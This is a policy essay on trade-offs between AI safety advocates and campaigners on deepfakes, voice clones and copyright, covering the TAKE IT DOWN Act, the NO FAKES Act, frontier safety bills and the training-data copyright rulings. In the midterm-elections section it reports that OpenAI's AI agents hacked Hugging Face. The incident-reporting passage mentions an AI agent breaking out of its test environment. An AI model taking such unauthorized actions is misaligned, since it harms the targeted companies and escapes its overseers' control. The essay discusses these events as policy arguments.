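# Political compromise between AI safety advocates and campaigners on deepfakes, voice clones and copyright

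## Who wants what from AI regulation

Two groups of campaigners in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want more regulation of how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it, but for different reasons. Safety advocates fear large-scale harm from the most capable systems, such as a cyberattack that AI carries out on its own or a system that its developers can no longer control. Other campaigners work on fake intimate images, fraud with copied voices and unlicensed use of creative work. These harms are "mundane" in the sense that AI already does them to identifiable people, not that they are trivial.

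Safety advocates back bills that would require developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents, among other duties. Campaigners on deepfakes, voice clones and copyright want platforms to remove deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos and recordings that falsely depict a real person. They also want a say over digital replicas, the legal term for AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness, including voice clones. Many want payment when a company trains a model on their work. Legislatures pass few AI laws in any year, so each group has reason to ask whether the other will compete with it for legislative time or help it win votes.

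### The parties

Among the safety advocates, Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for testing and oversight of advanced models. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, the California frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. These groups disagree about how much to ask for. Encode and ControlAI have also campaigned against deepfakes, so the two camps overlap.

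Creators' groups, which include unions, labels, publishers and artists' associations, want control over works, voices and likenesses. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters, gathered 16,000 signatures in June 2026 on an open letter supporting a federal law on digital replicas, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The Human Artistry Campaign is a wider coalition that includes both record labels and performers' unions.

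Groups for victims and children, such as RAINN (which works against sexual violence) and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, are concerned with intimate imagery. The problem has grown with "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide by lawyers who represent victims, reports that these apps had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026. It also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children whose likenesses appeared in sexual deepfakes in 2025. Both numbers are second-hand, from a firm that seeks clients in this field, and are better read as orders of magnitude.

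Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union also worry about abuse of AI, but they object that duties to remove content push platforms to delete lawful speech. They can therefore support one clause of a bill and oppose another.

The AI companies are divided too. Some build models, some run the platforms where deepfakes spread, and a few do both. OpenAI and Google support the main digital-replica bill, while NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposes it. Most of them would like one national rule instead of fifty state ones, and could ask for that in any negotiation.

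### The deepfake law in force

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images. Congress passed it on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Its first part, which took effect immediately, makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes (which the statute calls "digital forgeries"), without their consent.

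The second part gave platforms a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to offer people a way to report such an image and remove it within 48 hours of a valid report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces these rules. The FTC (2026) has opened a website for complaints and warns platforms of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the rules took effect, according to a summary on Newsroom America. The letters are a mild first step and do not yet show how strictly the agency will enforce the rules.

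Victims who want damages have to sue under laws other than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The lawyers' guide directs readers to the Violence Against Women Act and state statutes for civil claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also does not cover someone using an actor's voice to sell a product without permission, or releasing a song with a clone of a singer's voice.

### The deepfake bill still waiting

Creators' groups are counting on the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, S. 4591, led by Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, and reported an amended text six days later (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

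The core of the bill is a new federal property right for every individual to authorize or refuse the use of digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A living person could license the right but not sell it outright. A license would last at most ten years and require a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license would last at most five years and require a court's approval. These limits would not apply where a union contract already covers digital replicas, so unions such as SAG-AFTRA could bargain for their own terms.

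Heirs or other holders would have the right for ten years after its owner's death. They could then renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years, if they showed authorized public use. The committee added that a sound recording still on sale counts as such use. An estate with a back catalog on sale could therefore keep the right for decades by renewing it on time.

Anyone who makes an unauthorized replica available to the public is liable, as is anyone who offers a product designed mainly to make replicas of specific people without permission. An ordinary person or company is liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid knowing. A platform is liable only after it receives a notice or a court order, or if it deliberately avoids receiving one. After a notice, it must take the material down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", a looser standard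 than 48 hours. Sites that host users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the digital fingerprint of the first. An uploader may contest a removal, and the platform may then restore the material after 14 days unless the other side sues.

A successful plaintiff would receive the greater of actual losses (plus the violator's profits) and a fixed sum:

- An individual violator would owe $5,000 per work.
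- A company that is not a platform would owe $25,000 per work, as would a platform that had made a good-faith effort to comply.
- A platform that had made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work.

The bill exempts news, documentary, satire and parody, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Labeling a replica "made with AI" is not a defense.

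One provision of the NO FAKES Act helps explain why AI developers accept it. The maker of a general tool that can produce replicas is not liable for what users publish, as long as the tool is not designed or marketed mainly for unauthorized replicas. A chatbot or a general video generator would normally meet that condition. TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the supporters, next to SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association. The companies may have other reasons too, but supporting the bill burdens them much less than supporting audits of their own models would.

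The NO FAKES Act has wide backing, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass it. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. Its 16 Senate sponsors are split evenly between the parties. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee acted by voice vote, which leaves no tally of individual positions, and that four senators noted concerns, mostly about free speech. S&P Global (2026) therefore overstated the agreement when it described the vote as unanimous. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its placement on the Senate calendar, dated June 24. In November the talent agent Bryan Lourd was still urging Congress to pass it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors must introduce it again.

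### Why the mundane-harms side has no single demand

In Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Coons says the bill protects people whether they are Taylor Swift or an eighth-grader in Wilmington. The eighth-grader would gain a right, but it may not be the one she needs.

A student whose classmate has posted a fake nude image of her wants it removed quickly and may want the police involved. The TAKE IT DOWN Act offers both. She has no use for a licensing market in her likeness. The NO FAKES bill would also let her claim damages, but she would need a lawyer and a defendant with money. If the uploader contested a removal under that bill, someone would have to sue within two weeks to be sure the image stayed down.

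A record label wants a right that it can license, that lasts after the singer's death, and that the label itself can enforce. The NO FAKES bill would provide all three. A company with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services, or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings, could sue over a replica in its own name. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, on which the bill draws, has a similar provision for labels. An artist in dispute with a label may be less happy with this arrangement, so interests differ somewhat even within the creators' groups.

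The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not help a pensioner who sends his savings to a caller using a clone of his grandson's voice. Under NO FAKES the right belongs to the grandson, not the pensioner, and a private phone call probably does not count as making a replica available "to the public" anyway. Duties on banks, telephone companies and platforms that carry scam advertising would help the pensioner more. Those demands are pursued separately from the two measures. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update its impersonation rule in light of how platforms' advertising systems may spread scams, but that inquiry would not cover the phone call either.

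Writers, illustrators and news publishers object that companies trained models on their work without a license, and neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor NO FAKES deals with training data. A safety advocate who offers to support NO FAKES is therefore offering a lot to actors and record labels and something to victims of fake images, but nothing that addresses the writers' complaint.

British performers have tried to bring some of these interests together. More than 5,000 members of Equity, the UK performers' union, signed a letter calling for a property right that performers can license and a personal right for anyone to object to an unauthorized replica. Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness* also reports a poll commissioned by Equity, in which 86 percent of respondents wanted replication to require permission, 79 percent were concerned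 about AI-generated sexual abuse and 76 percent about fraud. Polls commissioned by a union tend to favor its cause, but the range of concerns suggests that the public does not separate these harms the way the statutes do. The British government has promised a consultation on digital replicas by the end of 2026 but has not committed to a new right.

### The terms of a trade

Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same matter. NO FAKES would bar state-law claims over a digital replica in an expressive work, such as a song or a film, unless an exception applied.

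A carve-out exempts certain laws or groups from a bill's general effect. NO FAKES exempts claims over digital replicas under state law that existed on January 2, 2025, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive. It also exempts state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date. A general likeness statute that a state passed in 2026 would not survive, at least for expressive works. These carve-outs are probably why NetChoice complains that the bill fails to provide the uniform national standard its sponsors promised.

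Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a frontier safety bill along these lines. Ceiling preemption displaces stronger state laws too. NO FAKES would work as a ceiling for new state laws on replicas in songs and films. If a state decided in 2027 to award singers $100,000 per cloned song, the federal clause would displace that claim just as it would a weaker one.

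A package combines separate demands in one bill, or in a set of bills that pass together, so that each side votes for the other's demands. The Senate approved one on a related subject in November 2026, by 62 votes to 33. According to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026), it combined faster permits for power plants and pipelines with a requirement that data centers pay for the energy they use. Fifteen Democrats voted for it although environmental groups denounced the permitting part.

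In logrolling, each side backs the other's clause in return for support for its own. It would be logrolling, for example, if SAG-AFTRA endorsed incident reporting for AI developers because safety advocates had endorsed the consent right it wants, even if the two clauses were in separate bills. The partner doesn't have to be another campaign group. In June 2026 Blackburn's office was negotiating with the White House over a package that would pair limited preemption of state AI laws with NO FAKES and child-safety rules.

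### Frontier safety bills and the states

Safety advocates have no federal statute to match the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but they have many pending bills. These range from audits to a ban, and differ as widely as the aims of the record label and the pensioner. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a post-election survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes a much more drastic proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until Congress had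 set up a federal agency.

The states show the same imbalance. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, finds criminal rules on deepfakes in "almost every state", while frontier safety laws are far scarcer. The best known is California's SB 53 of 2025, which Scott Wiener wrote as a state senator. Campaigners on deepfakes therefore have many state laws to protect from federal preemption, though the draft already exempts those on sexual and election-related deepfakes. Safety advocates have only a few state laws to protect, but these bind the companies they care most about, and one federal law could override them all.

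### The summer incidents and the midterm elections

Two developments in the second half of 2026 improved the safety side's bargaining position. In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Safety advocates could now cite a real incident in support of an argument that opponents had called speculative. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the bills that members of both parties put forward in response, including one whose two sponsors cited the hack directly. In September the head of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. This made it harder for company executives to tell Congress that activists had invented the fear. President Trump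 still publicly dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax".

The midterm elections of November 3 then gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Safety advocates have cited such numbers as a mandate, but the question combined AI with data centers, and the Associated Press credited the Democratic wave partly to anger over data centers and electricity prices. Some of these voters may have opposed a data center near their home without supporting audits of frontier models.

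The actions of members of Congress since then are better evidence of new strength. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Wiener won a House seat. Before the election, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing. With a Democratic majority, she may now advance her reworked FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

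Senate rules normally require 60 votes to end debate, so the Democratic majority needs at least four Republicans for most bills. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trump scorns the safety advocates' central claim, but he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and his White House was discussing NO FAKES in June. So for the next two years, safety advocates have more allies chairing committees than the deepfake campaigners do, but Trump is more likely to sign a bill the campaigners want.

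Democrats also flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so states are likely to pass more AI laws from January. As they do, companies will have more to gain from federal preemption, and both groups of campaigners will be able to demand more in return for agreeing to it.

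## Comparing the demands clause by clause

Negotiators trade clauses, and a bill's title is a poor guide to who gains from each one. For any clause it helps to ask which company would have to change its behavior, who could force it to, and what that person would get. The 48-hour removal duty for fake intimate images neither helps nor hurts safety advocates who fear loss of control over AI, so they can offer to support such a duty in exchange for something else. Clauses that help both sides are easier to agree on but less useful in a trade, since neither side needs anything in return for backing them.

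The table rates eight clauses that often appear in AI bills. The ratings are judgments about a typical draft, and a new definition can change any of them.

| Clause | What it does | Value to safety advocates | Value to campaigners on mundane harms | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for makers of deepfake tools | Makes developers pay if their products lack adequate safeguards | High if it covers general-purpose models, low if it covers only "nudify" apps | High for victims, who often cannot find the person who made the fake | AI companies and developers of open models resist it |
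| Notice and takedown | Obliges platforms to remove material after a complaint | Almost none | High for victims and performers | Civil-liberties groups fear that platforms will delete lawful speech |
| Watermarking and provenance | Marks AI output or records where a file came from | Some, mainly for tracing misuse | Moderate, because a label does not remove a fake | Strict versions can outlaw harmless open models |
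| Disclosure of training data | Obliges developers to reveal what they trained on | Some, if auditors can see the data | High for writers and artists, none for fraud victims | Companies claim trade secrets |
| Consent or licensing for training data | Obliges developers to ask or pay before training | Disputed | High for writers, artists and publishers | May favor rich firms or foreign developers |
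| Incident reporting | Obliges developers to tell an agency about serious failures | High | Low unless "incident" includes fraud and sexual deepfakes | A broad definition can swamp the agency |
| Whistleblower protection | Stops companies from punishing staff who report dangers or lawbreaking | High | Moderate | Little between the two sides |
| Pre-release testing | Obliges developers to look for dangerous abilities before launch | High | Low unless the tests cover deepfakes and voice clones | Extra tests add cost and delay |

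The effect of an incident reporting clause can depend heavily on how it defines an incident. A bill that counts only deaths and very large financial losses would not help a pensioner who lost his savings to a voice clone. But if the bill counts every fraud, an agency could receive thousands of deepfake reports and overlook the one about an AI agent that broke out of its test environment. A workable compromise would require immediate reports of severe events and periodic totals for common ones.

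Safety advocates could make a similar offer on testing. Developers who already check whether a model will help with a cyberattack could also check whether it will undress a person in a photograph or clone a stranger's voice from a short recording. The extra cost should be modest for a large company. Tests for child sexual abuse images need a separate legal provision, because a tester who produced such an image could be committing a crime.

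Both sides support disclosure of training data, but they need different things from it. A novelist has to know whether a company used her book before she can decide to sue, so a searchable list of works would serve her. An auditor checking whether a model was trained on instructions for making a pathogen needs confidential access to the data itself. A bill could provide the list without the access, and the safety side would then gain very little from supporting it.

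Whistleblower protection needs less adjustment. The same clause would cover an engineer who reports that managers skipped a safety test or downloaded pirated books.

### Liability along the deepfake supply chain

In February 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has also written about the risk of human extinction from AI, organized an open letter titled "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". The supply chain in question runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that distribute it, to the person who posts a fake. The letter asked governments to do three things:

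- make all deepfake child sexual abuse material a crime, even if the child is fictional
- set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them
- require developers and distributors of audio and visual software to prevent it from producing harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around

The open letter had more than 400 signers soon after its launch, according to Reuters (Tong, *'AI Godfather', Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter*), and more than 850 by February 23, according to Bloomberg Government (*Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes*, 2024).

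The signers came from groups that often disagree. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* names Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about loss of control, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. The organizers' announcement on PR Newswire adds Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, and Sarah Gardner, who runs a child-safety group. It also lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who have both publicly doubted that AI threatens human survival. Pinker and Etzioni could sign because the letter does not mention extinction. The organizers' list includes a film director, Chris Weitz, but no union or record-label officials, and the letter contains no demand for consent or payment.

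The demand for developer liability matters most to safety advocates. Opponents of frontier safety bills often argue that the maker of a general tool should not be liable for what its users do. A law making developers liable for weak safeguards on image generators would set a precedent against that argument in a case where the harm is easy to show and few legislators want to defend the product. A later bill on models that help with cyberattacks could then extend that rule.

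Requiring companies to make their image generators hard to misuse may also have a practical benefit for AI safety. To comply, a company must hire people to attack the safeguards and then fix the flaws they find. Safeguards against advice on weapons or hacking need the same kind of work.

These gains are uncertain. Many fake nudes come from small apps, often built on openly released image models, so enforcement could mostly affect firms that frontier safety bills would not cover. Damages for a deepfake would be small relative to a large developer's budget, while damages for a catastrophe could exceed what the company could pay. Liability alone therefore gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, and safety advocates would still need testing and audits before release.

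Negotiators should also check which standard of liability a bill uses. The letter's standard would expose the developer of a general video generator with weak safeguards to claims, but the NO FAKES Act would normally protect that developer because it exempts general tools. Safety advocates who endorse the NO FAKES version as a first step toward developer responsibility could strengthen the general-tool defense they hope to overcome.

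### AB 3211 and the problem of impossible standards

The letter's phrase "too easily circumvented" leaves courts to decide what a reasonable safeguard is. California's AB 3211, a 2024 watermarking bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, shows the danger of stricter wording. It would have required generative AI providers to put "maximally indelible" watermarks, meaning ones as hard to remove as possible, in their systems' output.

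An early version also barred websites that host AI models from offering any system that did not add watermarks. For older systems without watermarks, one way to comply was to publish a detector that recognized the system's output with at least 99 percent accuracy, as measured by an independent auditor. No one knew how to do that reliably for most existing models.

Open models posed the greatest difficulty. Anyone who downloads an image generator's code and weights can delete the part that adds the watermark, so the developer cannot guarantee that the mark will stay. Read literally, the early text could have forced hosting sites to drop thousands of harmless hobbyist models, while a model able to assist a serious cyberattack would have complied if it marked its output. The text would have done little for a victim of a fake nude, since a watermark does not take the image down and the abuser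 could switch to a tool that doesn't add one.

The Assembly passed the bill 62 to 0. A trade group for large software companies called it unworkable in April 2024, but OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported an amended version by August. The full Senate did not vote on it before the session ended, and California instead enacted a narrower transparency law for systems with more than a million monthly users.

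If safety advocates had supported AB 3211, the watermarking bill, as a favor to campaigners on deepfakes, they would have alienated open-source developers when they needed to reassure them about SB 1047, the frontier safety bill. They might easily have offered that support, because watermarking sounds like a modest request. Before endorsing a partner's technical clause, an ally should ask an engineer whether a small developer could comply using existing tools.

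### Copyright as a brake on AI development

Writers and artists want AI developers to license their work. Some safety advocates hope that requiring permission for every book and image would also slow AI development, leaving more time to learn how to control it. On this view, a safety group should back strict copyright rules even if it has no interest in royalties.

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) argued against such an alliance on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. By "neo-luddites" he meant mainly the artists who were then protesting against AI images. Matthew Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he now has a stake in the question, though that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

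One view is that AI progress depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms. A law that restricts only data leaves developers free to advance on the other two. If a government later lifts the restriction, developers could combine the newly available data with the computing power and algorithms they had built up in the meantime, and progress would jump. Researchers call this stored-up potential an "overhang".

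Barnett's main objection is that copyright would restrict the wrong things. Training data affects the kind of AI a developer builds, and some kinds may be easier to align, meaning to make them act as people intend. Copyright law selects data by ownership and age, which have no connection to alignment. He imagines a model that learned only from public-domain works and resembles a person from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose access to data they need for alignment. Quintin Pope, replying to the post, added that current models absorb human values largely by imitating what people write, so a smaller pool of writers would make the imitation less reliable.

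Barnett also worried about lock-in, since a legislature that has built one system of regulation may be slow to replace it with a better one. But he wrote that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, meaning before December 2027, helping friendly groups to pass poorly designed rules would be desperate but sensible. A reader who expects such systems by then can accept most of his reasoning and still reject his advice. However, he also predicted that safety advocates would get other chances to regulate AI for their own reasons, and the pending federal bills on audits and superintelligence suggest that he was right.

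Several replies disputed his picture of what artists want. The commenter c.trout pointed out that visual artists were asking for consent or compensation, not a ban on training with copyrighted work, and wanted the treatment musicians already received. This makes a model trained only on public-domain work unlikely. Jsevillamol went through the artists' probable demands and thought mandatory labels on AI content were slightly good for safety, but was undecided about opt-in rules for training data. He also doubted copyright would hamper alignment research, because the most useful data for it, such as people's scores and feedback on a model's answers, was unlikely to be public anyway.

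A commenter named scasper argued that a rule should be judged by how much it hinders alignment research relative to risky development. He wrote that strict intellectual-property law would reduce the revenue of companies that speed up risky work and could set precedents for other kinds of AI. He also thought Barnett had neglected sexual deepfakes used for harassment and blackmail, which he considered the most serious harm from image models.

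Vanessa Kosoy's reply explains when a limit on the data and computing power used to build AI would help. Suppose D is the amount needed to build a very powerful AI with the right algorithms but no attempt at alignment, A is the larger amount needed to build an aligned one, and M is the amount needed to build a very powerful AI by brute force with roughly today's methods, which she expects would produce an unaligned system. She guesses, with little confidence, that D < A < M. If so, a limit between A and M would block the brute-force route but still allow an aligned AI to be built. A limit between D and A would be the worst, because it would permit dangerous systems and rule out aligned ones. A limit below D would give people more time, but if a government raised it gradually, the limit would pass through the dangerous range between D and A.

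Copyright law provides no way to choose the right level. Judges decide whether a company copied unlawfully and what it owes, without asking how much data an aligned system would need. So even someone who accepts Kosoy's ordering has no reason to expect copyright suits to put the limit between A and M.

Chris_Leong, another commenter, feared that copyright limits would slow responsible projects in Western countries and leave less responsible ones elsewhere untouched. Some evidence suggests that companies can avoid copyright claims by training models abroad. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it could not show that the training took place there. A law could apply to any model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, but regulators would then have to inspect foreign data.

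A few safety advocates have proposed going further and paying for creators' lawsuits. They argue that lawsuits enforce existing laws, while companies can weaken new ones through lobbying. They compare the case to an environmental group that wants to stop a coal plant and finds that local residents are suing over the view. The group has a different motive, but each suit uses up the plant's money and time. Supporters also hope that funding creators would ease the resentment between safety researchers and people who work on present harms.

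Critics reply that nuisance suits would antagonize sympathetic people inside AI companies, that a lost case can set a harmful precedent, and that courts may move too slowly to matter. The coal analogy is also weak because the residents may win only if the plant goes elsewhere, but many creators would be satisfied if the AI company paid them and carried on.

### What the rulings mean for the brake

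American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). The decisions so far depend on fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

The best-known case concerns Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that the company had violated authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which a judge approved in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Authors and publishers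 receive about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Some authors opted out and are still suing.

The payment is large, but it penalizes how Anthropic obtained the books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that acquires books lawfully can train on them without a license. Acquiring them lawfully raises costs slightly but does not limit how much a company can train.

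Judge Vince Chhabria's 2025 ruling in a case against Meta was more useful to creators. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that "market dilution" could defeat the defense in a better-prepared case. Dilution means that AI output floods the market and reduces demand for the originals.

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused it a license, so ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 memos that a contractor prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, the editors' short summaries of points of law. The court rejected ROSS's fair use defense. According to National Law Review's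 *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges stressed that ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free, and chose the headnotes because it was easier.

The court also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Madigan (2026) takes the ruling as a warning to developers of generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, an analysis for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The title goes somewhat further than the decision. ROSS's product returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and the judges expressly distinguished it from generative systems, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes. The consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, still pending, may answer the question for generative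 AI. But if other courts also count lost license fees as harm, each new licensing deal will make unlicensed training harder to defend.

Even a broad win for creators would probably end with developers paying to use their work. Publishers who sue over lost license fees want to sell licenses, and the richest developers can best afford them. The two cases that have gone furthest fit this pattern. Anthropic, whose backers include Amazon and Alphabet, paid $1.5 billion and kept developing Claude. ROSS, a small company, closed early in the litigation and blamed the cost of the suit. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they support the complaint that copyright enforcement could leave a few large firms with less competition. Some safety advocates might welcome having fewer companies to regulate, but others fear the concentration of power, and creators might have fewer buyers for their work.

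Litigation is also too slow for a safety advocate who expects dangerous systems within two or three years. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and a trial court in Delaware still has to try the remaining issues and set damages.

The prospect of slower development is therefore a weak reason for a safety group to support licensing. Fairness to writers and a promise of their votes for audits are better reasons. Barnett warned that an alliance with a hidden motive might be mildly dishonest. Writers who learned that their partner wanted the lawsuits to drag on would also have good reason to leave the alliance when a company offered them a settlement.

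### The free-speech cost of backing NO FAKES

An alliance can also damage a safety group's standing with people outside both camps. If it endorses the NO FAKES Act to win over actors and record labels, it joins their years-long dispute with civil-liberties groups. In July 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology published a letter in which civil-society organizations said the bill endangered non-commercial speech (CDT 2025).

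The objections concern three parts of the bill in particular: its exceptions, its takedown system and its procedure for identifying anonymous users.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the exceptions form a closed list. The First Amendment protects speech unless it falls into a category that courts have excluded, such as fraud. NO FAKES would instead permit digital replicas only if they fit an exception. Courts would also have to interpret qualifications in some exceptions, such as "bona fide" or "consistent with the public interest". Cato points to Senator Peter Welch, who told the committee that the bill was needed against an AI-made attack ad on a Vermont congresswoman because the ad "was not satire". Courts usually protect political attacks strongly, so this example supports Cato's objection more than Welch's case for the bill.

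FIRE, a free-speech organization, made a related point about the 2025 text in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. Its example is a teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing a class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The exception for historical works would not apply if the video gave the false impression that Reagan had taken part. The example may be exaggerated, since showing the video to one class might not make the replica available to the public. Posting it online would carry more legal risk.

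The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects to the bill's basic design, which it describes as a federal system for licensing images, and would prefer to treat replicas as a privacy problem. The bill treats them as intellectual property, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from most claims over their users' posts, does not cover intellectual property claims. Platforms could therefore be liable for replicas their users post. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) warns that platforms would need filters that look for anything resembling a replica, which is harder than matching an exact copy of a song.

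Cato expects platforms to comply with complaints without reading them because they fear damages. It cites a technology trade association's calculation that about 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. That figure assumes the maximum damages, which apply only to a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply. At the lower rate for platforms that did, the same uploads would cost about $33 million, which is still enough to frighten a small site's operators. Studies of the similar takedown system for copyright have found that anywhere from 5 to 70 percent of notices were false or improper.

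A rights holder could also obtain a subpoena that forces a platform to identify an anonymous user. A court clerk would issue it without a judge reviewing the claim. Cato worries that this could expose whistleblowers and critics of governments, whom safety advocates also have reason to protect.

Not all creators support the bill. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) opposed last year's version, partly because it gave authors no way to answer a takedown notice. EFF, citing the law professor Jennifer Rothman, had earlier warned that the first draft would let record labels acquire performers' replica rights and use cheap AI performances instead of paying living musicians. The current limits on licenses reduce that risk but do not remove it.

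The sponsors reply that the bill exempts news, satire and similar uses. The 2026 version lets uploaders contest a removal, which answers part of the Authors Alliance's complaint, although Cato notes that they must have the counter-notice notarized and that the platform need not restore the material even if no one sues. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members depend on both free speech and recognizable voices, says that the bill respects the First Amendment, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). At the committee vote, Senator Ted Cruz stressed the need to protect political satire. *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* (Weld, 2026) reports that senators with concerns said they expected to resolve them before a floor vote.

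The critics are most persuasive on procedure. The sponsors could require platforms to restore contested material when no one sues, and could let a judge decide whether to reveal a user's identity, without weakening an actor's control over her voice. They would find it harder to satisfy EFF, which rejects the property right itself. EFF also opposes the takedown system in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and would rather build on the laws in 48 states that criminalize distributing intimate images without consent.

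A safety group can be a useful ally without accepting the whole NO FAKES Act. It can endorse the consent right and make its support for the rest conditional on those two changes, which would require SAG-AFTRA to give up very little. If it endorses the bill without conditions, it will find it harder to win civil-liberties groups' support for whistleblower protection, and it may lose the trust of Republican senators whose votes a frontier safety bill will need.

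## Choosing the form of the alliance

A safety group that endorses part of a partner's bill still has to decide how closely to work with that partner. It can sign a single letter, join a campaign on one subject, help write principles for a standing coalition, or take on both causes itself. A loose alliance takes little effort and is easy to leave, but a close one gives the partner more reason to help with votes that matter only to the safety group.

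### Joint letters and shared campaigns

A joint letter is easy to sign because signers only have to approve one text and owe each other nothing afterwards. The 2024 letter on the deepfake supply chain brought together people who disagree about extinction risk from AI. But a legislator who wants to soften a letter's demands has no one to negotiate with, and any signer can endorse a weaker bill the next day. A letter is most useful just before a vote, or when two groups have never worked together and want to see whether they can agree on a page of text.

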